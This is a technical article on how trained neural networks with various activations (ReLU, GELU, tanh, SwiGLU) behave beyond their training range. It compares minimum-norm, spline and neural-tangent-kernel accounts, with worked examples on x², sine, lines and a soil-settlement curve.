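Let g be a continuous, non-constant periodic function with lowest value m and highest value M. If a network levels off at a constant, g still takes both values in every period, so the largest error per period far from the data is at least (M − m)/2 in the limit, which is 1 for sin x. If the network follows a sloping line, the error grows without bound. For sin x, a constant prediction v has a mean squared error of 0.5 + v² over a full period, so in the limit no ReLU or tanh network can do better than always predicting zero.

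Adding units lets a ReLU network follow a periodic function further out, but not indefinitely. A zigzag has two kinks in each period, one at the peak and one at the trough. A network with one hidden layer of 512 units has at most 512 kinks, so it can follow at most about 256 periods. A deeper network can have more linear pieces, but still only finitely many.

The same limits also determine which functions these networks can approximate on the whole line. Van Nuland's approximation result for tanh networks, which covers continuous functions that fade to zero, extends to any continuous function of one input that approaches a finite value on each side. A constant plus one tanh unit can match these two values, and the remainder fades to zero. By a similar argument, ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function that approaches a straight line on each side. So if width is unlimited, only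 the tails of a continuous function can prevent these networks from approximating it.

Tame geometry, a branch of mathematics, gives a more general argument against endless waves. *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) surveys its use for neural networks. It deals with "definable" functions, which can only describe sets on the number line made of finitely many points and intervals. ReLU, tanh, the logistic sigmoid and nearly every other common activation are definable, and so are their sums, products and compositions. Sine is definable on the range from 0 to 2π but not on the whole line, where it is zero at infinitely many separate points. The output of a periodic, non-constant network of definable units would exceed its average on infinitely many separate intervals, which is impossible for a definable function.

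The argument applies well beyond small feedforward networks. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* (Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) shows that any fixed, finite feedforward network built from definable parts is itself definable. These parts include attention and normalisation layers, so the result covers transformers with a fixed sequence length. It covers recurrent networks, which feed their output back into themselves, only for a fixed number of steps. Periodic units, such as sin(wx + b), are not definable on the whole line, so the argument does not apply to them.

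This argument is broader than the theorems of Ziyin and colleagues, but its conclusion is weaker. It shows only that the output eventually stops oscillating, not that it becomes linear or constant.

### GELU and other smooth activations

Many networks use a smooth version of ReLU. One of the most common is GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Others are Swish, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and softplus, log(1 + eᶻ). As *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) explains, all three approach zero for large negative z and behave like z for large positive z.

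GELU differs from ReLU by |z|(1 − Φ(|z|)), which is never more than 0.17 and falls to 0.004 at |z| = 3. If we replace every ReLU in a one-hidden-layer network with a GELU and keep the weights, the output changes near the kinks but approaches the same straight lines far from them. The ReLU tail formulas therefore also apply to the GELU network. The table gives the right tail for several activations, in terms of the sums defined above. Swapping the plus and minus subscripts gives the left tail.

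| Activation | One unit, large negative z | One unit, large positive z | Right tail of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, GELU, Swish, softplus | 0 | z | line with slope A₊ |
| Leaky ReLU | αz | z | line with slope A₊ + αA₋ |
| ELU | −1 | z | line with slope A₊, lower by S₋ |
| tanh, softsign | −1 | 1 | constant c + S₊ − S₋ |
| Logistic sigmoid | 0 | 1 | constant c + S₊ |

Leaky ReLU keeps a small slope α, often 0.01, for negative z, so every unit contributes to both tails. In the three-unit network above, it would change the right tail slope from 2.5 to 2.47.

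Tanh and the sigmoid approach their limits exponentially, but not every activation that levels off does. Softsign, z/(1 + |z|), has the same limits as tanh but approaches them much more slowly. In the example with input weights 0.5 and 0.1, replacing tanh with softsign leaves the plateau at 7, but the output is only 6.0 at x = 30 and 6.88 at x = 300.

Rocha and colleagues use GELU to show how misleading it can be to judge a network from a single unit. A GELU unit rises on one side and is flat on the other, so one might expect a GELU network to diverge on one side and flatten on the other. But units can face in either direction, depending on the sign of their input weight. For the simplest pair,

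GELU(x) + GELU(−x) = xΦ(x) − xΦ(−x) = x(2Φ(x) − 1) = x erf(x/√2)

The second step uses Φ(−x) = 1 − Φ(x). The error function, erf, tends to +1 on the right and −1 on the left, so the sum grows like |x| on both sides, even though each unit grows on only one side.

They then checked this on a network with one hidden layer of 64 GELU units, trained to fit x² on the interval from −3 to 3. The trained network had 34 units with positive input weights and 30 with negative ones. The sums of aⱼwⱼ over the two groups, +5.50 and −5.93, matched the slopes measured at x = 200 and x = −200. The network's outputs at those points were about 1,100 and 1,180, while the target is 40,000 at both. Multiplying the slopes by the distance from zero gives 1,100 and 1,186, so the slopes account for almost the entire output.

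Rocha and colleagues repeated the experiment at widths from 4 to 128 with three seeds each. Of the 15 networks, 14 had input weights of both signs and diverged on both sides. The exception fit worst among the networks of its width. All its input weights were positive, so every unit fades to zero on the left and the output returns to the constant c.

An even target such as x² therefore usually leads to units of both signs, but it doesn't require them, as the second network for |x| showed. Initial weights normally have random signs, so the units in a 4-unit network all start with the same sign in one run out of eight. For 64 units, the chance is about 1 in 10¹⁹. Unless training changes many signs, such exceptions should be limited to very narrow networks. Rocha and colleagues also restrict their claim about divergence to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers.

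### Gated units

Some modern activations give networks curved tails. Many language models use a gated unit called SwiGLU, which multiplies a Swish by a second weighted sum of the inputs. For one input, it computes Swish(wx + b)·(vx + d). When wx + b is large and positive, the Swish is close to wx + b, so the product grows like wvx². The right tail of a network with one layer of SwiGLU units is therefore in general a parabola. Its x² coefficient is the sum of aⱼwⱼvⱼ over the units with positive wⱼ, where aⱼ is the output weight of unit j.

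Two of these units can even represent the quadratic target exactly. Since x·Swish(x) equals x²/(1 + e⁻ˣ), adding the mirror-image unit gives

x·Swish(x) + (−x)·Swish(−x) = x²/(1 + e⁻ˣ) + x²/(1 + eˣ) = x²

for every x. No finite ReLU, GELU or tanh network of the kind described above can do this. Training between −3 and 3 could still produce other weights, with a different x² coefficient.

*PowLU* (2026) blames SwiGLU's x² growth for many of the extreme activation values seen while pre-training a large language model, and proposes a replacement that grows more slowly for large positive inputs.

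## Predicting what happens just past the training data

The tail formulas give a ReLU network's output beyond its outermost kink, but that kink can lie far past the training data. If the starting weights and biases are standard normal, the kink positions −b/w follow a Cauchy distribution, which has heavy tails. In a network of 512 units, about 25 kinks (5%) then lie between 3 and 6. If the training data end at 3, the network could bend at each of these kinks and still fit the data perfectly.

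In practice such bends are hardly visible. Xu and colleagues found that the outputs of trained ReLU networks became almost linear immediately outside the training range. Training must explain this. One account assumes that training ends at the fit with the smallest weights. Another analyzes gradient descent in networks so wide that no single parameter has to move far.

### The fit with the smallest weights

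Weight decay adds a penalty to the training loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. A single ReLU unit computes a·max(0, wx + b), and its output stays the same if w and b are multiplied by a positive number and a is divided by that number. Among these equivalent versions, ½(a² + w²) is smallest when |a| = |w|, where it equals |aw|. Since |aw| is also the size of the change in the network's slope at the unit's kink, weight decay in effect penalizes bends in the learned curve.

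Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, worked out the exact charge for networks with one input and unlimited width. The smallest possible value of ½Σ(aⱼ² + wⱼ²) for a curve is the larger of two numbers:

- the total change of slope along the curve
- the absolute value of the left tail slope plus the right tail slope

The second number appears because the hidden units must also produce any overall slope. Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, removed this number by adding a linear term with unpenalized coefficients to the network. The fit with the smallest weights is then the one with the least total change of slope.

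Hanin proved that every such fit is a straight line from the second-to-last training point onwards, so beyond the data it continues the line through the last two points. A bend past the last point would add to the total without improving the fit. A bend between the last two points would also add to it, because the curve has to pass through both.

For x² at the integers from −3 to 3, the segments between neighbouring points have slopes −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, so the slope changes by 10 in total. The last slope is 5, so the prediction at x = 6 is 9 + 3·5 = 24, while the target is 36. To match the target's slope of 6 at x = 3, the curve would have to bend between 2 and 3, which would raise the total change in slope to 11.

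If the points are a distance h apart, the last slope is 6 − h and the prediction at 6 is 27 − 3h. Denser data bring the prediction closer to 27, the value on the tangent, but never above it. Noise can undo this gain because the line depends on only two points. With a spacing of 0.1 and independent noise of standard deviation 0.1, the prediction at 6 has a standard deviation of about 4.3.

The theorem covers networks with one input and one hidden ReLU layer that are wide enough to fit the data exactly. The penalty excludes the biases and the linear term, which Hanin acknowledges is not standard practice. Hanin does not study optimisation, and calls it "plausible but by no means obvious" that gradient descent with a vanishing weight decay reaches one of these fits.

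Without the unpenalized linear term, the network with the smallest weights need not extrapolate even a straight line. Suppose such a network learns y = x on the interval from −3 to 3. Representing the line everywhere takes two units and has a weight penalty of 2 by the formula of Savarese and colleagues. The function max(0, x + 3) − 3 fits the same data with one unit and a penalty of 1, but it stays at −3 for every x below −3. A function that fits the data but has slope ½ on both sides of the interval also has a penalty of 1.

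The same thing happens with x² if the training interval is 1 to 3. With dense data, the smallest-weight fits have right tail slopes from 4 to 6 and predict values from 21 to 27 at x = 6. On the symmetric interval from −3 to 3, the two tail slopes cancel, and the linear term makes no difference.

Researchers have not yet settled whether gradient descent without weight decay reaches fits with small weights in ordinary one-input networks. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023) describes the bias of gradient descent in ReLU regression as not well understood. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) fully characterises the solutions, but for networks with one or two hidden units and high-dimensional inputs.

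### The neural tangent kernel

The other account starts from a single gradient step. Let ∇f(x) be the list of slopes of the prediction f(x) with respect to every parameter. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors and the learning rate η is small, one step changes the prediction at any input x by approximately

−η Σ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

K(x, x′) measures how much an error at x′ changes the prediction at x. Training points inside the interval affect predictions outside it through K.

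K changes as the parameters change in a small network, but in a very wide one with suitable random starting weights, each parameter moves so little that K stays almost constant. In the limit of infinite width, K equals its average over the random starting weights, which is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

With K fixed, each step depends linearly on the current errors, so the end of training can be calculated directly. If the network starts out as the zero function, it ends as

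f(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ)

with the numbers cᵢ chosen so that f passes through every training point. Of all the parameter changes that would fit the data in this linear approximation, gradient descent makes the smallest one. The kernel account therefore involves the smallest change from the starting weights, whereas Hanin's result involves the smallest final weights.

For one input and one hidden ReLU layer with standard normal weights and biases, the features given by Xu and colleagues lead, up to a constant factor, to

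K(x, x′) = 2(xx′ + 1)(π − |arctan x − arctan x′|) + |x − x′|

Anyone can put this into a spreadsheet, solve for the cᵢ and read off the infinitely wide network's prediction at any x.

### Straight lines, and their slopes

Xu and colleagues used the kernel to prove that an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer approaches a straight line along every direction from the origin. At distance t along a direction v, the slope over any further step differs from a constant β by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/t.

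The proof depends on which units have yet to switch on or off as the input moves outward. A unit with weights w and bias b is on at the point tv when w·v + b/t is positive, so the bias matters less as t grows. With one input and standard normal weights and biases, 10.2% of the kinks (the points where units switch) lie to the right of 3, 5.3% to the right of 6 and 1.1% to the right of 30.

The theorem does not give the distance at which a particular network's output becomes straight, because the constant in the rate depends on the training data. It also does not imply that the line continues the curve's slope at the edge. For x² at the seven integers, the kernel formula above gives a curve whose slope drops from 5.0 just inside x = 3 to 3.36 just outside it. Beyond that the curve is almost straight, with a tail slope of 3.31, and it predicts 19.0 at x = 6. Denser data raise the slope just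 inside the edge to 6 but leave the prediction at x = 6 close to 19. The curve has a corner at the edge because the kernel has a corner at x = x′.

Xu and colleagues also proved that 2d training points, consisting of d perpendicular vectors and their opposites, are enough to recover a linear function of d inputs exactly. For randomly drawn data, they proved that the trained network converges to a linear target as the number of points grows, if the region the data come from includes a connected set that reaches in every direction from the origin. With one input, this means data on both sides of zero.

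The proof for the 2d points leaves out hidden biases. For one input, every kink is then at zero, so the network consists of two half-lines and one point on each side determines it. With biases, the recovery is no longer exact, because a bias acts like an extra input fixed at 1 and the data can never cover every direction. Fitting the kernel formula above to y = x at two points gives a tail slope of 0.59 for points at ±1, 0.84 for ±3 and 0.96 for ±10.

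### Gradient descent and splines

The corner at the edge disappears if nearly all the learning happens in the output layer. This happens in very wide networks with the usual starting weights, because the gradient for each input weight is proportional to its unit's output weight, which is of order 1/√n for n units.

Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, proved what one-input ReLU networks learn in this setting. Let g be the trained function and g₀ the random function the network computes before training. Of all the smooth functions that fit the data, g is within an error of order 1/√n of the one that minimises

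∫ ρ(x) (g″(x) − g₀″(x))² dx

The curvature penalty ρ depends only on how the input weights and biases were drawn. If ρ is constant and g₀ is zero, the result is the natural cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, with zero curvature at its two end points. The theorem applies to the data minus a suitable straight line, and only between the first and last training points.

The closed-form solution for several input variables predicts how the network should behave outside the training data. With one input variable, it reduces to the cubic spline Σλⱼ|x − xⱼ|³ + ux + v, where Σλⱼ = 0 and Σλⱼxⱼ = 0. Beyond the last training point, these conditions cancel the cubic and quadratic terms, so the spline becomes a straight line. For x² sampled at the seven integers from −3 to 3, the spline's slope at 3 is 5.42, so the line reaches 25.3 at x = 6.

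Without the subtraction, the hidden units must also supply the constant and the tilt. Some of the units that supply them are on throughout the training interval but switch off beyond it, which bends the curve. If the input weights are ±1, the biases are uniform between −6 and 6, and only the output weights learn, the prediction at 6 falls to 24.2.

A replication of Jin and Montúfar's result tested networks on curves with ten points each. Inside the data range, networks trained on a sine and a parabola approached the natural spline roughly as fast as the theorem predicts. The replication then held out the last third of the points on the sine. Past the remaining points, the network continued as a descending straight line, while the computed spline curved upwards. The theorem makes no prediction there, so this difference does not contradict it. A natural spline has no curvature at its last point,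 so the upward bend comes from how the software extended the curve. From the closed-form solution, we would expect the network to continue in a straight line.

### How starting weights and weight decay change the edge

Jin and Montúfar's formula shows how the starting distribution affects the fit. For standard normal weights and biases, ρ is proportional to (1 + x²)², so the penalty on bending is 100 times as large at x = 3 as at zero. The fit therefore does more of its bending near the centre. When the training data are x² at the integers, this lowers the slope at the edge from 5.42 to about 5.2 and the prediction at x = 6 to about 24.6.

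If the initial weights and biases are drawn uniformly from the same range, as they are by default in PyTorch, the penalty is constant only for inputs between −1 and 1 and grows as x⁴ outside that interval. Scaling the training inputs to that interval gives the ordinary natural spline, as does keeping data from −3 to 3 and drawing the biases from a range three times as wide as that of the weights. Jin and Montúfar show that a partly trained network resembles a smoothing spline, which fits the data less closely to reduce curvature. If training stops early, the network's slope at the edge of the data may therefore not have reached its final value.

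All of this assumes that the kinks hardly move. Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019) worked out when that is true in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*. For a unit with input weight w, bias b and output weight a, very small gradient steps keep a² − w² − b² constant. If the input weight and bias are much larger than the output weight, training changes almost only the output weight, and the kink hardly moves. They call this the kernel regime, and for uniform starting distributions it gives cubic splines. If the output weight is much larger, the kinks move during training and gather at some of the training points. This adaptive regime favours a curve of straight segments between those points. When the last segment is straight, the network extrapolates along the line through the last two points, as in Hanin's theorem, even without weight decay.

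The overall scale of the starting weights has a similar effect. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2020), the researchers trained a network of 10,000 ReLU units several times from the same starting weights, multiplied by a different factor each time. Large factors gave curves resembling cubic splines, whose shape depended on the relative scale of the two layers. As the factor shrank, the curves approached straight segments regardless of the starting weights. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) also concludes that the starting scale determines which kind of spline a network learns.

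*The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026), a study of a physics fit, describes a convenient way to vary the scale of the starting weights. The standard starting variance is 2 divided by the combined width of the two layers a weight connects, and the paper raises this variance to a power γ. For one input and 512 hidden units, going from γ = 1 to γ = 1.5 cuts the standard deviation of the starting weights from 0.062 to 0.016. Someone running a toy test could repeat it at several values of γ to see whether the slope just past the edge of the training data changes.

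Weight decay and the scale of the starting weights also interact. In *Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra* (2023), networks with 200 ReLU units learned |x| from 15 evenly spaced points between 1 and 2 and their mirror images, which left a gap from −1 to 1. With small starting weights and no weight decay, the networks came close to |x| inside the gap. With larger starting weights and more weight decay, they came closer to max(|x|, 1), which is flat there. Both curves have a total change of slope of 2, so minimising the size of the weights does not favour either one. Strong weight decay also made the fit less accurate. The choice of optimiser mattered far less than the starting weights and the weight decay.

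Many training programs apply weight decay to the biases too. By the same rescaling argument as before, a kink at position x then adds √(1 + x²) times its change of slope to the penalty, so the same change of slope is penalised more the farther it is from the origin. *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (2023) proves that with this penalty, the smallest-weight fit to n points has at most n − 1 kinks, whereas without it some of the smallest-weight fits have infinitely many.

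### Training data far from the origin

The origin is special for the ReLU kernel because standard starting weights put most of the kinks there. Kim studied a very wide ReLU network whose training data all lie extremely far from the origin in one direction. By Kim's theorem, the network's predictions near the origin, far outside the data, follow a quadratic curve instead of a straight line.

A single training point far to the right shows how this happens. By the kernel formula, the network's prediction is then proportional to

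1 + πx + 2x·arctan x

For small x, this function is close to 1 + πx + 2x². On the data's side of the origin, the function straightens into a rising line, and on the other side it levels off. The quadratic is only a local approximation. It replaces the function's exact last term with 2x², which gives 0.50 instead of 0.46 at x = 0.5, and 2 instead of 1.57 at x = 1. Kim's theorem states that all derivatives beyond the second vanish in the limit, but this function has a fourth-order term, so it is safer to rely on the quadratic only very close to the origin.

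The result does not conflict with the theorem of Xu and colleagues, which concerns points far from the origin. The result matters to someone who trains on raw calendar years, or on an interval such as 100 to 106, and tests near zero. Centring the inputs on the training data avoids this case, because the origin then lies inside the training interval.

### Tanh networks and ordinary widths

Hanin's theorem has no counterpart for tanh. Jin and Montúfar extend their result to some other activations, but not to tanh, because their extension requires that multiplying the input by a positive factor multiplies the output by a power of that factor. In the replication, tanh networks trained on a sine still approached the natural cubic spline inside the data range at about the same rate as ReLU networks.

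Outside the training range, a tanh network's output eventually levels off, and small input weights delay this. If the input weights are still close to standard normal after training and the biases are negligible, about 34% of the units are more than 1% short of their limits at x = 6, and about 3.5% still are at x = 60.

In networks of ordinary width, the kernel changes during training. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) handles this by adding up the kernel's contributions along the whole training path. On this view, extrapolation fails when the prediction for a test input depends on combinations of parameters that the training data hardly affected. In an experiment on handwritten digits, training on 0 to 4 clearly separated the gradients of those classes but left the gradients of the unseen digits 5 to 9 mixed together.

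Changing the architecture can also make the straight-line prediction wrong. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that including just one layer normalisation keeps an infinitely wide network's output bounded, however far the input is from the data.

### Where the accounts agree and differ

When the data surround the origin, all the ReLU accounts predict a straight or nearly straight line just past the edge of the data, but they differ on its slope. The table gives their predictions when the data are x² at the integers from −3 to 3. The spline rows assume that the network starts as the zero function and that a suitable line has been subtracted from the data.

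| Account | Slope just past 3 | Prediction at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights (Hanin) | 5 | 24 |
| Output layer learns, uniform start (natural spline) | 5.42 | 25.3 |
| Output layer learns, normal start (weighted spline) | 5.2 | 24.6 |
| Both layers learn, fixed kernel (NTK) | 3.36 | 19.0 |
| Tangent to the target | 6 | 27 |

The accounts also differ in what affects the prediction beyond the data. Under Hanin's theorem, moving any point other than the last two has no effect there, and neither does the random seed. In the kernel and spline accounts, every training point affects the prediction, and so does the network's random initial function. An experimenter can remove this last effect by duplicating every hidden unit and giving each copy the opposite output weight, so that the network initially outputs zero everywhere. A direct test is then to change the training value at x = 0 and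 retrain. If the slope just past x = 3 changes, the network is not at Hanin's smallest-weight fit.

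## What trained networks do on lines, quadratics, sine waves and saturating curves

We can use the main accounts of ReLU training to predict the result for any target before looking at the experiments. The table lists two predictions for each of five standard targets, with training points at the integers from −3 to 3. One continues the line through the last two points, as in Hanin's theorem. The other comes from the neural tangent kernel, which describes a very wide network in which both layers learn.

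| Target | True value at 6 | Line through last two points | Neural tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 6 | 5.6 |
| absolute value of x | 6 | 6 | 5.9 |
| tanh x | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.58 |
| sin x | −0.28 | −2.16 | −0.31 |
| x² | 36 | 24 | 19.0 |

Both accounts come close on the line and the absolute value, but fall far short on the parabola. The kernel's figure for the sine is nearly right by accident. Its prediction is almost flat and misses the trough at x = 4.7, where it is about −0.1 and the sine is −1. For tanh networks, theory predicts only that the output levels off somewhere.

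### Four targets side by side

Ziyin and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on x, tanh x, sin x and x², using data from −5 to 5 with a gap between −1 and 1. Across 21 runs of each setting, the ReLU networks continued in straight lines outside the data and the tanh networks levelled off.

The error from extrapolating in a straight line depends on the target's slope at the edge of the training range. At x = 5, tanh x has a slope of 0.0002, so a straight continuation is about as good as a plateau. The parabola has slope 10 there, and its tangent reaches 75 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. The sine is just past a trough and has slope 0.28, so its tangent stays between −1 and 1 until about x = 12.

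The gap in the middle is also an easier test for some targets than for others. A straight line across the gap, from −1 to 1, is never more than 0.06 from the sine, but it misses the bottom of the parabola by 1. Ziyin and colleagues found that both kinds of network crossed the gap and extrapolated beyond the data "in a naive way" on the sine, with tanh slightly smoother. They give no error figures, so the experiment shows the shape of the tails but does not test any explanation of their slopes.

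### How straight the ReLU continuation is

Xu and colleagues tested the straight-line prediction over a much wider range of settings. They trained ReLU networks with two or four layers and widths of 64, 128 or 512, and varied the learning rate, batch size, optimiser and starting weights. The targets were quadratics, cosines, square roots and sums of absolute values, with one, two or eight inputs and 20,000 training points each.

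For each of more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings, they picked 5,000 random directions and computed about 100 predictions along each, from the edge of the training data outwards for ten times its range. They then fitted a straight line to these predictions and calculated R², the share of the variation that the line explains. They state in the main text that R² was always above 0.99, but the more careful figure in the appendix is that more than 96% of the values were above 0.99.

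A straight line can fit even a clearly curved function with an R² close to 0.99. Between x = 1 and x = 11, the best straight line has an R² of 0.956 on the true parabola and 0.982 on the true square root. The results therefore rule out networks that continued either curve correctly, but a network could still bend noticeably just past the edge of the training range and reach 0.99.

The networks failed to extrapolate the quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. The straight-line theory gives a rough estimate of the errors to expect. Suppose a network learns x² on the interval from −1 to 1 and then follows the tangent at x = 1, which is 2x − 1. Its average error is 11% of the true value between 1 and 2, 40% between 1 and 5, and 59% between 1 and 10. For the square root, the tangent at x = 1 is too high, reaching 5.5 at x = 10, where the true value is 3.16.

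Xu and colleagues used cos(2πx) and ended the training range at 0.5 or 1, where the curve has a trough or a peak and its slope is zero. An ideal straight-line continuation is then a constant −1 or +1, which makes the cosine a lenient test of straight-line extrapolation. Even so, the constant's mean squared error over whole periods is 1.5, three times that of always predicting zero.

### Lines

On linear targets, the same networks extrapolated well across many settings. Xu and colleagues trained them on inputs between −5 and 5 or between −10 and 10, and tested them as far out as 50. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) also reports that ReLU networks had much smaller extrapolation errors on polynomials of degree one than on those of higher degree.

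*Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* reports a less favourable result for the line y = x. The networks had three hidden layers of eight units each and trained for 10,000 steps on numbers between −5 and 5. Outside that range, networks with every nonlinear activation were inaccurate, and more strongly curved activations gave larger errors. Tanh and sigmoid failed consistently, as they must far enough from the training range. PReLU, a leaky ReLU that learns its slope for negative inputs, did somewhat better because its units often ended up almost linear.

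The ReLU-like networks can represent the line exactly, so their failure needs another explanation. They were much narrower than those of Xu and colleagues, and all used a single learning rate of 0.01. Either difference could have contributed to the failure, and the two experiments can't separate their effects. The kernel prediction of 5.6 instead of 6 also suggests that small errors on a line are normal, even in very wide networks.

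The same paper tests networks on adding two numbers. The baseline in its main comparison used ReLU6, which is ReLU with its output capped at 6. On a scale where an untrained network's error is 100, the baseline's error was 0.2 inside the training range and 42.6 outside it. A network of capped units levels off like a tanh network, so this result doesn't show whether ordinary ReLU networks can extrapolate sums.

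Extrapolation also depends on which side of zero the training data come from. When Xu and colleagues restricted some inputs to positive or negative values, or fixed one input at a constant, the error on linear targets was much larger. The kernel formula shows the effect with a single input. If the training points for y = x are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the infinitely wide network gives 5.7 at x = 6, close to the true value, but −0.7 at x = −3, where the true value is −3.

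### Absolute values and sawteeth

Rocha and colleagues give two conditions for exact extrapolation. The network must be able to compute the target exactly (representability), and the training data must determine the right continuation (observability). For ReLU networks, they take observability to mean that every kink in the target lies inside the training interval.

The absolute value |x| meets both conditions, and Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero recovers it with almost no error outside that interval. Because the same kind of network succeeds when the target is made of straight pieces, a failure on x² cannot simply be due to the optimiser or a shortage of data.

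Their contrasting example is a sawtooth with fifty teeth. The training data cover only the first three. A network with about a hundred hidden units can represent the whole sawtooth, but the remaining kinks all lie outside the data, so putting kinks there does not reduce the training error, however many points are sampled from the first three teeth. If each tooth is 2 wide and 1 high, and the data end at the bottom of the third tooth, the network continues downwards with slope −1. By the end of the fiftieth tooth it is at −94, while the sawtooth is back at zero.

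Rocha and colleagues describe both outcomes but report no measurements for either. In the plots Xu and colleagues give for |x|, one network extrapolated the function correctly and another, which differed only in its hyperparameters, did not.

Observability is also a matter of degree. Suppose the target is |x| and the training interval runs from −3 to 0.1, so the data cover only a short stretch of the rising side. A fit that is within 0.01 of the target throughout that stretch can still have a slope that is wrong by 0.2, which makes the prediction at x = 6 wrong by about 1.2. If the data extend to 3, the same accuracy limits the slope error to about 0.007 and the error at x = 6 to 0.03.

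The one-sided line shows that the kink rule is not quite enough. The function y = x has no kinks, so a training interval from 0 to 3 satisfies the rule, yet the kernel prediction is badly wrong on the left because max(0, x) fits the same data with a single hidden unit. Even with data on both sides, another kink could always lie just beyond the edge, but |x| is recoverable in practice because training then usually avoids unnecessary kinks.

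### Parabolas

Rocha and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units on x² from −3 to 3 and tested them as far out as 6. The networks' predictions matched x² almost exactly inside the training interval but diverged from the curve immediately outside it.

Rocha and colleagues describe the ReLU continuation as approximately 6x − 9, the tangent at x = 3. This agrees with the smallest-weight and spline accounts for dense data, while the kernel account predicts a much lower line. This is only a rough check, because they infer the line from a slope of about 6 at the edge and do not report a fitted slope. The measured tail slopes of their GELU network, 5.50 and −5.93, are also much closer in magnitude to the tangent's slope than to the kernel's 3.3.

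The sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, while the last value in the training data was 9. The output weights and constant set the plateaus, which need not equal 9. The network has to match a slope of about 6 at the edge of the data, and smooth units cannot stop rising at once. If the slope fades exponentially, the further rise equals the slope at the edge times the distance over which the slope falls by a factor of e. A rise of 11 to 14 then corresponds to a distance of 1.8 to 2.3.

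When a network levels off on a parabola, its prediction stays bounded but its error does not, because x² keeps growing. The error eventually exceeds that of a network that continues in a rising straight line. At x = 12, the plateau at 23 is 121 too low, while the tangent gives 63 and is 81 too low. Rocha and colleagues therefore misdescribe the error as "bounded rather than unbounded" when they call this a gentler failure than ReLU's.

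Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on noisy values of x² from 1 to 2 and tested it from 2 to 10. Its average error was 85.1% of the average true value. The tangent at x = 2 has an error of 52%, and the constant 4 has an error of 90%. If the network's predictions were too low throughout, they averaged about 6.2, which is only a little above the last training value of 4, so the network barely followed the curve.

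### Sine waves

A tanh network trained on a sine should level off at some height outside the training interval. Aguilar and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units on sin x from −π to π. The error was 0.3% inside the interval and 155.9% over the next full period, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points over three seeds. They describe the continuation as a smooth curve that eventually levels off. A constant prediction of −1 has an error of 157% on the same measure, so the result is consistent with a curve that keeps falling past π and flattens out near −1.

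They also trained the same architecture on a different target, the polynomial

x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

This polynomial stays within about 1% of the sine on the training interval but rises steeply beyond it, to about 796 at 3π. The network trained on the polynomial had an error of 154.3% against the sine, almost the same as the network trained on the sine. Against the polynomial, both had errors of about 100%, because their predictions were tiny compared with its values. The predictions beyond the interval therefore came from the network and its training, and hardly depended on which of the two targets was used.

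Dakhmouche and Gorji found similar failures with sigmoid networks that had three layers of 16 units. The mean squared error was 1.172 on a sine and 1.592 on a more complicated periodic function. The error on the sine is more than twice the error of 0.5 that always predicting zero would give, though this comparison is approximate because their test windows may not cover whole periods.

### A curve that levels off after the data end

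*A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* tests a curve that engineers extrapolate in practice: how far a building sinks as the soil beneath it compresses. The settlement after t years, in millimetres, is

S(t) = 100(1 − e^(−t/2))

Three networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 units, were trained on 20 observations of settlement from the first two years. They fitted these data to within 2 or 3 mm on average. The true settlement is 63.2 mm at the end of year 2 and 99.3 mm at year 10. For year 10, the tanh and sigmoid networks predicted 60 to 61 mm, which is 39% too low. The ReLU network predicted about 290 mm, nearly three times the true value.

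The shapes of the tails explain the direction of these errors but not their size. At year 2 the true curve is rising by 18 mm a year, and its tangent there reaches 210 mm at year 10. The ReLU network reaches 290 mm by then, so it must have risen by about 28 mm a year, which was the slope of the true curve shortly after year 1. Over years 2 to 10, the tangent would have a root mean squared error of 57 mm, compared with 104 mm for the network.

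The tanh and sigmoid networks have a similar problem. Their predictions for year 10 are lower than the true settlement at year 2, so they must have flattened out or turned back near the edge of the data, while the true curve was still rising steeply. Repeating the year 2 value would have given a root mean squared error of 29 mm, slightly lower than the networks' 32 mm.

A network can have such slopes and still fit the data closely inside the interval. An error that changes from −2.5 to +2.5 mm over the last half-year of data shifts the slope by 10 mm a year, which adds 80 mm of error over the next eight years. Anyone repeating the test should therefore check the slope at year 2 before blaming the activation function for the whole error.

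Tanh units are also perfectly capable of following this curve. The function

−20,071 + 20,171 tanh(0.25t + 3)

uses a single unit and stays within 0.25 mm of S(t) for every t from zero onwards. Its output weight is enormous, so training from ordinary starting weights is unlikely to find it. In the terms of Rocha and colleagues, the target is representable to within any reasonable tolerance, and the difficulty is with what the data reveal.

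Knowing the formula would only partly solve this problem. The curve 120(1 − e^(−0.38t)) has the same form and stays within 1.6 mm of the true settlement for the first two years, but it reaches 117 mm at year 10. An engineer with 20 observations and measurement errors of 2 or 3 mm would be quite unsure which curve was right.

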